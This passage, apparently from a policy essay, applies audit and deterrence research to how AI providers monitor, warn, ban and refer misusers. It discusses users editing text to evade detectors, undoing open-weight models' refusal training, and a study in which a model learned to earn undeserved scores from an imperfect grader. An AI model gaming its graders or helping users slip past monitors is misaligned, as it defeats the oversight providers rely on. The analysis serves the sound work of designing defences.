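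Admitting only people from recognised institutions would give each institution a reason to supervise its members, since it could lose access too. Shavell similarly recommends extending liability for judgment-proof offenders to others who have more to lose and some control over the offender, such as an employer. But Anthropic's biology cases all involved working scientists, and the chikungunya work was to take place at a military research institute. Institutional membership is reasonable evidence that someone is a scientist, but weaker evidence that their project is safe.

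### Referral to the police

A referral to the police can lead to a punishment far worse than losing any account. It can also help when the account was never important to the harm. In February 2026, a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, left nine people dead. OpenAI had banned the perpetrator's ChatGPT account in June 2025, and staff had considered telling the police, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026).

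O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, described the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account. Human reviewers banned it and considered a referral, but they didn't find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI's rules required for one. After the police named the perpetrator, OpenAI discovered a second ChatGPT account that its system for finding repeat violators had missed.

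More monitoring compute might have found the second account, but it wouldn't have changed the decision about the first, which OpenAI had already detected and reviewed. The threshold for telling the police was what mattered, because a ban was unlikely to deter or incapacitate someone planning a shooting, who could carry it out without a chatbot.

Seek Your Sounds' *Tumbler Ridge school shooter ChatGPT account banned* reports that OpenAI had set that threshold high partly because police visits can distress the people they check on. By the time of O'Leary's letter, the company had lowered it. A referral no longer requires the user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under the new rules. She also wrote that experts had begun helping to refine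 the criteria "several months ago", which suggests that OpenAI may have changed its rules before the shooting without rechecking accounts it had already banned.

Lawyers for the plaintiffs suing OpenAI allege that the company's safety team recommended calling the police and that its leaders overruled it, according to CJDC-TV's *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors launch 30 new lawsuits against tech company OpenAI*. OpenAI disputes claims about its internal decision-making, according to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

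It's easy to say afterwards that the company should have called the police, but a looser rule also sends them to many harmless people. Suppose a provider flags 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and ten of the users will attack someone. A strict rule refers 500 accounts, including four of the attackers, and a looser rule refers 5,000, including eight. The looser rule therefore requires 1,125 more referrals for each additional attacker it identifies. If each referral costs $2,000 in police time and distress, that comes to $2.25 million. If the police then prevent one attack in four, each prevented attack costs $9 million. (All of these figures are invented.)

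That seems worthwhile to prevent a mass shooting, but the answer would change if the police could prevent only one attack in a hundred, or if people in distress stopped confiding in chatbots because they feared a visit from the police.

### Warnings, suspensions and worse

Police referral also helps with marginal deterrence, because someone who seeks a weapon can then face more than the ban they would get for sending spam. Suppose a referral has a 5% chance of leading to a punishment the user would pay $1 million to avoid. At a 20% detection probability, the referral adds $10,000 to the expected sanction for seeking the weapon (these figures are also invented). Redwood's proposal sets a larger penalty for the worse offense. Someone who only tries to get around the safeguards faces a permanent ban and perhaps a lawsuit, while evidence of bioterrorism goes to the FBI.

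The usual sequence of warning, suspension and ban works only if the provider can recognise repeat violators. Suppose a ban costs a user $100 and the provider detects 20% of violations. A user who is one violation away from a ban faces an expected sanction of $20 for the next violation. If they can replace the account for $2, the expected sanction falls to 40 cents, and the new account starts with a clean record.

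Because accounts are cheap to replace, a suspension is also useful only if it is short. The free user who values access at $100 a year loses about $1.92 during a one-week suspension, which is less than the $2 cost of a new account. They will probably wait and then return to an account that still carries the warning. A one-month suspension would cost them more than $8, so they would replace the account instead. The longer suspension would barely increase the penalty, and the provider would lose track of the user.

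## What audit experiments show about deterrence

The calculations so far assume that people commit fewer violations when the chance of detection rises. A provider can't test this by counting bans, because bans can rise while violations fall. Suppose a guard model catches 10% of 1,000 violations, and the provider replaces it with one that catches 20%. If the higher risk deters 200 violations, the new model catches 20% of the remaining 800, and bans rise from 100 to 160. To measure deterrence, researchers have to vary the chance of detection and measure violations the same way at every level.

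Governments have let researchers run audit experiments on taxpayers, village officials, mayors and factories. Most of these experiments vary the chance of an audit, which is only part of the probability of detection, because an auditor can miss a violation or fail to prove it.

### Warning taxpayers about an audit

In January 1995, Minnesota's tax department wrote to 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers, telling them that it would examine their next state and federal returns and might also review earlier years if it found irregularities. *The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment* (Coleman, 1996) compared the change in their tax payments with the change in a control group that received no letter. The letter raised the stated chance of an examination to 100%, while the usual chance was probably very low, as it was for federal audits.

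Low- and middle-income taxpayers who got the letter paid $87 more in state tax than the control group, an increase of about 6%. The standard error was $36, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about $16 to $158. But the sample overrepresented people with low incomes or business income. Weighting it to match the population reduced the increase to $41 with a standard error of $24, so it could be due to chance. The balance due at filing, a less noisy measure, rose by $51 with a standard error of $18.

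*Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit* (Slemrod, Blumenthal and Christian, 2001) found that a higher chance of audit had a much larger effect on people with more opportunity to cheat. In the low- and middle-income group, people who had business or farm income and also made estimated tax payments (quarterly payments on income without withholding) paid $186 more in tax, an increase of almost 10%. Everyone else in the group paid $36 more. The effect was not statistically significant among people without such income or payments.

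The results for high earners are harder to interpret. On average, those who got the letter paid $288 less than the control group, but the standard error was $2,482. A statistical test that gives less weight to extreme cases did detect a modest fall in payments. Coleman calls the response mixed, partly because more of the high earners who got the letter reported additional taxable items. Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod (1998), in *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance*, suggest that the fall makes sense if an audit is a negotiation, because someone who expects to bargain over a tax bill may want to start from a lower figure.

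*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports a larger experiment in Denmark, covering more than 40,000 people who filed income tax returns. The tax agency thoroughly audited a random half and deliberately did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. Both the earlier audits and the letters significantly increased self-reported income. Neither affected income that employers or banks had already reported to the agency, because there was almost no evasion on that income to deter.

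The Danish result fits the enforcement model well, because an audit adds little to the probability of detection when the tax agency can already compare a return with an employer's records. Likewise, a second guard model won't deter many more users if the first already catches nearly all the violations they might attempt.

### Whether people respond to the probability itself

A letter from the tax office might frighten people whatever audit probability it mentions. The Minnesota experiment couldn't rule this out, because the control group got no letter. Bérgolo, Ceni and colleagues (2017) solved this problem in *Tax Audits as Scarecrows* by sending letters to every firm in their Uruguayan experiment and varying the contents.

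In one experiment, small and medium-sized firms that paid value added tax (VAT) received letters about taxes. One group's letter contained general tax information. Another group received the same letter with estimates of the audit probability and the penalty for evasion. On average, similar firms had an 11.7% chance of an audit within three years, and evaders paid a penalty of 30.6% on top of the tax they owed. Adding the estimates to the letter raised VAT payments by 7.0% over the next year, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 11%.

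The researchers calculated the stated audit probabilities from random samples of 50 similar firms, so the probabilities varied by chance from 2% to 25%. Firms that saw a higher probability did not pay more than firms that saw a lower one. The estimated effect of one more percentage point was a 0.06% fall in VAT payments, and the 95% interval excludes an increase of more than about 0.4%. The standard model, as Bérgolo and colleagues calibrated it to Uruguay, predicts an increase of about 4.5%. The size of the stated penalty also made no detectable difference.

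In a survey nine months later, firms that had received no audit statistics thought they had a 40.7% chance of an audit, more than three times the true figure. Firms that had received the statistics put it at 35.2%. The letter therefore seems to have increased tax payments while making firms think an audit was less likely. However, a firm that has started paying more tax may reasonably expect less attention from auditors.

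Bérgolo and colleagues conclude that audits work like scarecrows, frightening people who pay little attention to the odds. That seems right for the main experiment, but the evidence for it from higher-risk firms is weaker. The tax agency told half of these firms that they had a 25% chance of being audited in the following year, and told the other half 50%. The 50% group paid an estimated 5.4% more. This difference isn't statistically significant, but it is nearly as large as the 7.0% effect in the main experiment. In Denmark, people responded more to a letter saying they would certainly be audited than to one giving a 50% chance.

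Deterrence may therefore depend more on whether people think about audits than on the exact probability of being audited, at least when that probability is low. If AI users react to the existence of monitoring but not to its accuracy, a provider will get most of the available deterrence from a modest system that users know about. The provider would then have to justify any further compute by the additional responses blocked and offenders removed.

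### Audits of officials and factories

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied road building in 608 Indonesian villages. Each village normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Before construction began, officials in randomly chosen villages learned that an audit was certain. Olken then sent engineers to dig samples from the finished roads, estimate what each road had cost, and compare that with what the village claimed to have spent. The engineers used the same method everywhere, so closer auditing couldn't by itself change the measure of corruption.

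In the villages without guaranteed audits, 27.7% of the reported spending was missing. Audits reduced this share by 8.5 percentage points (standard error 4.4), so the true effect could be from almost nothing to about 17 points. Other statistical specifications gave reductions between 4.8 and 9.1 points.

Almost 20% of the money still disappeared when an audit was certain, because village officials had little reason to fear prosecution. Auditors reported problems in 90% of the villages, but these were mostly procedural failings such as missing receipts, which prosecutors couldn't use to prove theft, and prosecutions were rare anyway. The main penalty was embarrassment, because the auditors read their findings aloud at a village meeting, and perhaps a lost election. In audited villages whose head faced an election within two years, missing spending fell to about 6%. This supports the earlier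 argument that detection and penalties can be complements, although the result comes from a subgroup.

Some officials may also have switched to a form of corruption that the auditors didn't check. Relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road in audited villages than in other villages (standard error 6 points). Olken acknowledges that relatives might have been better workers, but finds some evidence for favouritism.

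An experiment in Brazil is a more realistic test for most enforcers, who can't promise to audit everyone. For *Audit risk and rent extraction*, Zamboni and Litschig (2018) worked with the federal audit agency, which raised the annual audit risk from about 5% to 25% for 120 randomly chosen municipalities. It announced the change publicly in May 2009 and wrote to the mayors. A year later it audited 30 of these municipalities, along with others that had faced the normal risk.

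The higher audit risk reduced the share of audited procurement money involved in corruption by about 10 percentage points and the share of purchases with evidence of corruption by about 15 points. Most of the reduction came from purchases in which officials had considerable discretion over the supplier. Health services and compliance with the rules for cash benefits did not detectably improve, even though the audit risk rose by the same amount.

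Penalties and ease of proof probably explain much of this difference. According to Zamboni and Litschig, an official who breaks procurement rules can face fines and jail, and the paperwork makes violations fairly easy to prove. A health worker who closes a clinic early risks at most their job, and auditors can't easily settle a dispute about its opening hours. Compliance with the cash benefit rules was already high, probably because neighbours and local administrators can see how many children a family has.

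For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to double the inspection rate for randomly chosen factories. Compliance rose only slightly. The regulator had already been directing its ordinary inspections at the factories it expected to be dirtiest, so many of the extra, randomly assigned visits went to factories it had less reason to inspect. The researchers estimate that the inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have.

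AI providers are likely to face both problems. A guard model that checks every exchange has an "audit rate" of 100%, like the treated villages in Indonesia, but it deters people only if it detects violations and the provider can act on them. Doubling the monitoring compute may achieve little if most of the extra checks cover harmless conversations.

### How long the effects last

The effect of letters seems to fade. In Uruguay, VAT payments were 10.4% higher in the first two months after letters with audit statistics arrived. In the second year, the average effect was about half the first year's and no longer statistically significant. Bérgolo and colleagues note that a similar letter in another study had largely stopped working after 18 months. A letter about the public services the country loses to evasion raised payments by 5.1% in the first year but had almost no effect in the second.

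The Minnesota study covers one year's taxes, and each Indonesian village built one road, so neither experiment shows the effect of a permanently higher audit rate. In Brazil, the audit risk returned to about 5% after a year. Zamboni and Litschig can't rule out that officials merely postponed corruption until then, or moved it to projects that federal auditors didn't check.

One review of earlier research describes both lasting and temporary effects of monitoring. When the city of Buenos Aires began comparing what its hospitals paid for basic supplies, prices fell by about 15%, and they were still about 10% lower nine months into the crackdown. In Puerto Rico, audits just before an election reduced corruption by about 67%, but the difference had disappeared by the next audits. In India, a programme that recorded nurses' attendance initially reduced absences but had stopped working after 18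 months because its own administrators had undermined it.

People may learn more from being audited than from a letter. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* notes that Brazilian mayors don't know the audit risk precisely, so an audit can change what they expect. It found that a past audit reduced later corruption by about 8%, a fairly small effect.

An audit can also make people less honest if it misses much of what they hid. In a laboratory experiment, Kasper and Alm, in *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance*, varied how much undeclared income an audit uncovered. Effective audits made people more honest afterwards, while ineffective ones made them less honest. This could matter a great deal for AI services, because a chatbot user can learn within seconds that a request has got through, whereas a taxpayer may wait years to find out how good the auditors are. Publicising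 a weak monitor might deter people at first, but repeat offenders would soon learn how weak it was.

### Comparing the responses

The table converts each result to the response to ten additional percentage points of audit probability, the most useful common scale for a monitoring budget. The conversion assumes that responses are proportional to the change in probability, which they probably aren't. It also uses the federal audit rate of about 2% as Minnesota's starting audit probability.

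| Setting | Chance of an audit | Estimated effect | Effect per ten points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota income tax, low and middle incomes | About 2% to 100% | 6% more tax paid | 0.6% more tax |
| Uruguay VAT, main experiment | 2% to 25% over three years, as stated in letters | None detected | 0.6% less tax (upper limit 4.1% more) |
| Uruguay VAT, higher-risk firms | 25% or 50% in the next year | 5.4% more tax paid, not significant | 2.2% more tax |
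| Indonesian roads | 4% to 100% per project | 8.5 points less spending missing | 0.9 points |
| Brazilian procurement | 5% to 25% per year | 10 points less money involved in corruption | 5 points |

The Brazilian response looks more than five times as large as the Indonesian one, but the two measures differ. If officials steal a tenth of a contract's value, the Brazilian measure may count the whole contract as money involved in corruption, while the Indonesian measure counts only the stolen tenth as missing. Even so, we should expect such a gap if the first few points of audit risk deter the most people. Presumably few village heads would steal at a 25% risk of audit but not at a 100% risk.

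We can also roughly estimate the proportional fall in violations from two of the studies. In Indonesia, the 8.5-point reduction is about 31% of the money that would otherwise have gone missing. For Uruguay, Bérgolo and colleagues divide the 7.0% increase in payments by an estimated evasion rate of 26% and get a 27% reduction in evasion. If the evasion rate is a share of all the tax that firms owe, the reduction is closer to 20%, because the 7.0% applies only to the 74% they were already paying.

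A prominent threat of an audit reduced violations by roughly a fifth to a third in these two settings. This is useful, but far from the complete deterrence in some of the worked examples. The uncertainty is also large, particularly in Indonesia, where the 95% interval runs from about zero to 62%.

### Certainty, severity and the return on enforcement

Research on crime also suggests that detection matters, perhaps more than severe punishment. *Criminal Deterrence* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2017) reviewed about twenty years of economic research and found considerable evidence that more police reduce crime, but much less evidence that harsher sentences do. Police also reduce crime by arresting people who would otherwise have offended again, so the comparison is imperfect, but it makes a policy of heavy penalties and rare detection look less attractive.

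Wang, Du and colleagues (October 2026) found a similar result when they audited a language model. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, they trained a small model to earn high scores from an imperfect automated grader, audited some of its answers with better graders, and fined it for scores it didn't deserve. They varied the audit probability from 2% to 20% while keeping the expected fine constant. Each tenfold increase in audit probability raised the trained model's win rate against its earlier version by 3.9 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5).

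Part of the explanation applies only to training, where rare, very large fines dominated the updates to the model. A person deciding whether to break a usage policy doesn't learn this way, so the experiment provides little evidence about deterring users.

To set a budget, an enforcer also needs to know how much its spending returns. Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2023), in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, estimated this for the US tax authority. They found that an additional dollar spent auditing taxpayers in the top tenth by income yields more than $12 in revenue, compared with $5 for taxpayers in the bottom half. They also followed taxpayers whom the authority had audited at random, and found that higher payments in later years brought in at least three times as much as the audit itself.

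An AI provider could copy this method, though it would have to count harm averted instead of tax collected. It could randomly choose some accounts with minor violations for closer monitoring and prompt warnings, treat similar accounts as usual, and later use the same offline classifier to measure violations in both groups. Suppose closer monitoring of 10,000 accounts costs $50,000 and reduces violations from 2.0 to 1.7 per account over six months. If each violation causes $40 of harm, the provider averts $120,000 of harm, or $2.40 for each dollar it spends. (These figures are invented.)

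This calculation would miss any violations that users moved to other accounts or providers. The tax results also suggest a drawback of immediate bans. People keep paying taxes after an audit, so the tax authority benefits from their greater honesty for years. A provider that bans a user for a minor violation gives up any improvement a warning might have produced.

### What carries over to AI users

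Tax and procurement authorities know whom they are auditing. The Uruguayan letters went by certified mail to named business owners, who had been registered with the tax agency for 15 years on average. Many AI users have only an email address attached to their account.

The penalties also differ greatly. The Uruguayan firms paid an average of about $7,770 in VAT in the year before the experiment. If such a firm evaded 26% of what it owed, it kept about $2,730. If caught, it would have to repay that amount plus a 30.6% penalty, or about $3,570 in total. At an 11.7% audit probability, and assuming that the audit finds all the evasion, the expected cost is about $420. The free user in the earlier example, who can replace a banned account for $2, faces an expected cost of 23 cents at the same probability per attempt. Doubling the probability would add about $420 to the firm's expected cost and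 23 cents to the user's.

Even $420 is much less than the $2,730 the firm gains, so financial self-interest alone doesn't explain why most firms pay most of their VAT. Fear or a sense of duty must also motivate them. AI users may feel some of this too, but a sentence in a usage policy is surely less frightening than a certified letter from the tax office. Fear is also likely to be weaker among people who have already lost several accounts and know how little that hurt them.

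Firms and officials can shift their misconduct to areas the authority doesn't check, but they can't easily escape its jurisdiction. An AI user can move to another provider or to an open-weight model, so a provider that sees violations fall by 30% may have reduced total harm by much less. If half of the deterred users did equal harm elsewhere, the true reduction would be 15%.

Deterrence also depends on who the violators are. The tax studies include many ordinary people who cheat a little and could easily stop, so they are good candidates for deterrence. Some people who misuse AI are similar, such as a marketer who generates fake reviews for a client. But an organised fraud operation depends on its violations for income, and someone planning an attack may not care about any penalty a provider can impose.

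The experiments are therefore a reasonable guide to how business customers and verified professionals might respond, since the provider knows who they are and they have a lot to lose from a ban. Violations are also often a small part of their activity, as tax evasion is for most firms. For anonymous free accounts, the results are closer to an upper limit on deterrence, and the true effect could be near zero.

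This difference could decide whether extra monitoring is worth its cost. Suppose, using invented figures, that a provider has 1,000 violations a month, each causing $500 of harm, and that 200 of them come from verified business accounts. Better monitoring would cost $100,000 a month. If it deterred 30% of all violations, it would avert $150,000 of harm and pay for itself. If it deterred 30% of violations by business accounts and none by other users, it would avert only $30,000. To cover the remaining $70,000, the monitor would have to prevent another 140 violations a month by blocking responses or removing offenders.

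## How users respond to monitoring

A monitor deters people only if they expect it to catch them. When deciding whether to break a rule, a user relies on their own estimates of the detection probability and the sanction, p̂ and ŝ, and offends if

g > p̂ × ŝ

The true detection probability determines how many responses the provider can block and how many accounts it can ban. If a provider raises it from 10% to 20% per attempt and no user notices, the provider catches twice as many violations but deters nobody new. A false rumour of a crackdown would deter users without raising the detection probability, at least until people found that their requests still got through.

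Users also learn from their own attempts. Suppose a user thinks the provider is equally likely to detect 20% of violations or 1%, so their average estimate is 10.5%. If ten violations in a row have no visible consequence, Bayes' rule reduces the estimate to about 3%. The user would reach the same estimate if the provider had detected all ten and was silently collecting evidence for a ban. Delayed review therefore weakens deterrence until the user hears about it.

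### What users can know

According to Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues in *Short of Suspension*, a warning can deter people only if it reaches them, gets their attention, makes sense to them, changes their view of what they stand to gain and lose, and makes clear how to avoid the penalty. A usage policy explains what to avoid, but presumably few users read it. A warning sent to a particular account is much harder to miss.

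Users can't tell from news of bans how likely a violator is to be caught. Anthropic issued 11.4 million bans in six months, but users would also need to know how many violators the company missed.

Refusals are the most common signal users get, but they are ambiguous. The served model may have declined, or a guard model may have blocked the answer, and in either case the user doesn't learn whether their account is at risk. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) suggests that people may see an occasional refusal as caution but repeated refusals as incompetence. A user who decides that the chatbot is incompetent doesn't learn how likely they are to be detected.

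Refusals might still influence people's sense of what is acceptable. In a user study, *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that how a chatbot responded explained about 22% of the variation in participants' ethical judgments, while the user's intent explained almost none. But those judgments were about how chatbots should behave, and may have little effect on what people later ask for.

Publishing the true detection probability would increase deterrence only if users currently underestimate it. The Uruguayan firms in the tax experiment greatly overestimated their audit risk, and it isn't clear whether AI users overestimate or underestimate their risk of detection.

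### Evidence from Facebook and Twitter

No published study appears to have measured whether warnings or bans make people break an AI service's rules less often. *RAW* (2026) addresses a related but different question, presenting a causal method for measuring aversion to refusals in deployed models. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) told some people using an AI writing assistant that a detector would analyse their text, but didn't suggest that detection would have consequences. The closest evidence comes from social media.

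*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) studies 412 million comments by 1.3 million American Facebook users. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold, which made them harder to find, and deleted those above a higher threshold. It warned people whose comments it deleted, and also barred those with a recent violation from posting for 24 hours.

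Comments just above and just below a threshold are nearly identical, so comparing the later behavior of the users who posted them gives a good estimate of the effect of crossing it. The table shows the change in how many of each user's later comments Facebook hid or deleted.

| What happened to the user's comment | Next 7 days (95% interval) | Next 28 days (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted, with a warning | −0.117 (−0.151 to −0.084) | −0.192 (−0.291 to −0.092) |
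| Deleted, with a warning and a 24-hour suspension | −0.107 (−0.187 to −0.027) | −0.277 (−0.483 to −0.072) |
| Hidden, no recent violation | +0.007 (−0.011 to +0.026) | +0.032 (−0.007 to +0.071) |

First-time offenders just below the deletion threshold had an average of 0.23 later violations in the first week. Deletion with a warning cut that by about half, partly because people posted less. Their comments fell by about a third that week, so violations per comment fell by only about a quarter.

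Horta Ribeiro and colleagues describe the effect on rule-breaking as long-lasting. This may overstate its duration, because more than half of the four-week reduction among first-time offenders came in the first week. The effect may have faded, or users whose content was not deleted may also have started breaking fewer rules.

Hiding comments had no detectable effect. One likely reason is that users got no warning, which would fit the idea that people respond only to enforcement they notice. But hiding was also applied to milder comments, so the study doesn't show whether the lack of a warning or the mildness of the comments explains the result.

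In threads with 20 or fewer comments, deleting a comment also reduced violations by other participants. AI providers shouldn't expect this benefit, because most chatbot conversations have only one human participant.

Yildirim and colleagues found a smaller effect in their Twitter experiment. They identified 4,327 people who regularly used hateful language and followed one of 27 recently suspended accounts. They randomly assigned these people to a control group or to one of six public warnings that they too could lose their accounts. Over the next week, a warning reduced the share of tweets containing hateful language by an average of 0.7 percentage points from about 7%, a relative fall of 10%.

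The most respectful warnings may have reduced hate speech by 15% to 20%, but the effect had disappeared a month later, according to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *Warnings May Reduce Hate Speech on Twitter, New Study Finds* (2021). Warnings that stressed the consequences of suspension seemed least effective, although the differences between versions were small. Yildirim and colleagues suggest that the warnings may have made people think about their language rather than fear punishment.

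The warnings came from strangers with about 100 followers each. An official warning might work better, or it might provoke a backlash that the experiment couldn't detect.

These results suggest that warning users promptly is worthwhile for an AI provider, mainly because it costs so little. They give much less support for spending heavily on detection in the hope of lasting deterrence. A provider could copy the Facebook design without randomising anything, since its guard models already produce scores and its staff already set thresholds. It would only have to compare accounts that scored just above and just below the threshold for a warning.

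### When users adapt to the detector

A user who knows what triggers a monitor may disguise a violation instead of giving it up. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg, 2026) analyses this choice with a mathematical model of the detectors that schools and others use to find AI-written text. Each writer decides how much of the work to give to a language model and how much to edit the result. The detector measures one feature of the text, such as the frequency of words that language models overuse, and flags anything above a threshold. Writers value quality, but they also want to avoid being flagged and to limit the effort they spend on writing and editing.

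Writers who cannot edit the language model's output can avoid a flag only by using the model less. Writers who can edit easily may keep using it and remove the feature that triggers the flag. Some people who previously wrote everything themselves may even start using the model if the detector would flag their own prose too, since they would have to edit either way. Editing removes the model's most obvious faults, which makes its strengths more attractive.

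In an example with invented scores, the penalty for a flag is so large that the writer always edits to avoid one.

| | Writing alone | Using the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Quality before editing | 20 | 13 |
| Effort of writing | 6 | 0 |
| **Net benefit without a detector** | **14** | **13** |
| Quality after editing | 25 | 28 |
| Cost of editing | 8 | 16 |
| **Net benefit with a detector** | **11** | **12** |

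The writer works alone when there is no detector, but when there is one, the writer does better by using the language model and editing its output. A heavier penalty wouldn't change this, because the writer already avoids every flag.

Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that a detector can't increase anyone's use of the language model if at least one of these conditions holds:

- Editing the feature away is impossible.
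- The feature makes the text better, or at least no worse.
- Removing a bit more of the feature costs at least as much when the original text contained more of it.

Monitoring may not reduce AI use. For example, if users can't edit the AI's output, those whose own writing would pass the detector will use AI less only if the penalty outweighs what they lose by doing more of the work themselves.

Introducing a detector never increases the feature it detects, even if students use the language model more. A school that counted suspicious words could therefore think its detector was working while students delegated more of their essays. An AI provider could make the same mistake if it measured violations with the guard model that users are adapting to. The Facebook study has the same weakness because it counts only the comments that Facebook acted on.

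There is weak evidence that users adapt to monitoring. Many style words in computer science abstracts became more common and then less common between 2022 and 2025, a pattern that was much rarer in earlier periods. Authors may have removed these words to avoid looking dependent on AI, but newer language models may also have stopped overusing them.

The second condition suggests that a guard model should check for whatever makes the answer valuable to the offender. A prompt's wording may have little to do with that value, but an answer without the dangerous instructions is useless to the offender. This is another reason for a guard model to read the served model's outputs as well as the prompts.

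The model assumes that users know the exact threshold, but a provider can partly control what they know. Announcing that monitoring exists and has led to bans can raise p̂ without helping anyone adapt, while publishing exact thresholds would help offenders adapt. Immediate warnings remind careless users of the rules, but also help determined users adapt by showing them which attempts failed. Warnings therefore make most sense for minor violations, although honest users blocked by mistake would also like an explanation.

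### When a ban moves the harm elsewhere

Yildirim and colleagues point out that people banned from one platform may move to a more radical one. For an AI provider, the effect of a ban depends on what the user can do with the next-best model. Suppose the provider blocks a share b of the user's attempts and each success causes harm h. At the next-best model, these figures are b′ and h′. If a banned user has a probability r of switching and would make the same number of attempts there, the ban reduces total harm when

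(1 − b) × h > r × (1 − b′) × h′

A more capable alternative raises h′, and better safeguards on it raise b′. Suppose a successful violation causes $1,000 of harm with the provider's model and $400 with a weaker model that blocks nothing. If the provider blocks 30% of attempts, the average attempt on its model causes $700 of harm, so a ban reduces harm even if every banned user switches to the weaker model. If the provider blocks 90%, the average attempt causes only $100 of harm, so a ban reduces harm only if fewer than a quarter of banned users switch.

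Good blocking can therefore weaken the case for a ban, because the user does less harm where the provider can stop most of their requests. I wouldn't push this too far

A user whose requests keep failing may switch even without a ban. The condition also ignores the chance that a ban will deter other users, and the risk that a persistent user will eventually find a reusable weakness. For the most dangerous subjects, that risk alone may justify a ban.

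The most important alternative is an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that developers can't apply monitoring or bans to every copy of such a model, and that users can often easily undo its refusal training. A company that hosts the model for customers can still monitor them, but b′ is close to zero for someone who runs a copy privately.

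Open-weight models are a few months behind the leading ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a score that a proprietary model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months on its own general index early in the year.

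For cyberattacks, AISI estimated a gap of 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) put the gap at the upper end of AISI's July range. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had broadly held. Moonshot had said that it reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026), but in AISI's tests the model performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June.

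Public tests may make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones. A few months can also mean a large difference in ability. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the earlier Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a British and American assessment of hacking ability in July, while top American models averaged 76.2%.

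But a model well behind the best can still be dangerous. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that one such model could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

A ban can keep a new capability from someone only until open-weight models catch up. If that takes five months from launch, a ban at launch denies the user five months of access, while a ban four months later denies them only one. This is another reason to monitor most heavily just after a launch. The delay can also prevent some harm permanently if defenders use it to fix weaknesses that the user would have exploited with the new model.

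### Casual violators, criminals and state-backed groups

Casual violators, such as someone who wants a few fake reviews, are the most likely to respond to a warning, and the Facebook results are probably the best guide to how they would behave. They could easily try another chatbot, but many won't bother.

Committed criminals are harder to deter, and whether they switch to another model depends on what their work requires. If an open-weight model writes scam messages well enough, a ban does little more than interrupt scammers briefly, and switching may save them money. In AISI's July tests, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro was also less capable. If the crime needs the best available model, blocking and bans can prevent much more of it.

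State-backed groups have the least to fear from losing an account, and they can afford to run open-weight models on their own hardware. Some use the leading companies' models anyway. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the American defence contractor Booz Allen, cites a large espionage campaign, conducted almost entirely by AI, that Anthropic discovered in 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Monitoring is unlikely to deter such groups, but it can deny them the best model for a while and allow the provider to warn their targets.

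There is little public evidence on how much monitoring would reduce the harm each group causes, so the figures below are invented. They show the annual effect of a monitoring programme at one provider.

| Offenders | Harm without monitoring | Reduction at this provider | Harm that moves elsewhere | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual violators | $2m | $1.0m | $0.1m | $0.9m |
| Committed criminals | $10m | $6.0m | $3.0m | $3.0m |
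| State-backed groups | $5m | $1.5m | $1.2m | $0.3m |
| Total | $17m | $8.5m | $4.3m | $4.2m |

If the programme cost $5 million, it would cost more than the $4.2 million of harm it averts after displacement. A provider relying on its own records would put the harm averted at $8.5 million and conclude that the programme was well worth the money. Most of the displaced harm comes from criminals, so the provider would need to know what they do after a ban to tell whether the programme was worthwhile.

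## Random, targeted and adaptive monitoring

The amount of harm a monitoring budget prevents also depends on which accounts the provider checks, and when. Light checks can cover every exchange because the first stage of a cascade uses so little compute. Deep checks, such as having an AI agent read months of an account's history or an employee review a case, are too expensive to use on everyone, so the provider has to ration them. Users may change their behaviour once they work out how the provider chooses whom to check.

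### Why a heavier penalty may not reduce violations

The calculations so far assume that the provider chooses a detection probability and sticks to it. *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (Tsebelis, 1990) instead treats crime as a game in which criminals and the police respond to each other. Game theorists call this an inspection game.

Suppose a user can gain $20 from a violation, and a deep check of the account costs the provider $1. A check always finds a violation in time to prevent the $50 of harm it would cause. The user keeps the $20 but suffers a $100 sanction. (These figures, like those in the other worked examples below, are invented.)

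| | Provider checks | Provider doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| User violates | User loses $80; provider pays $1 | User gains $20; $50 of harm |
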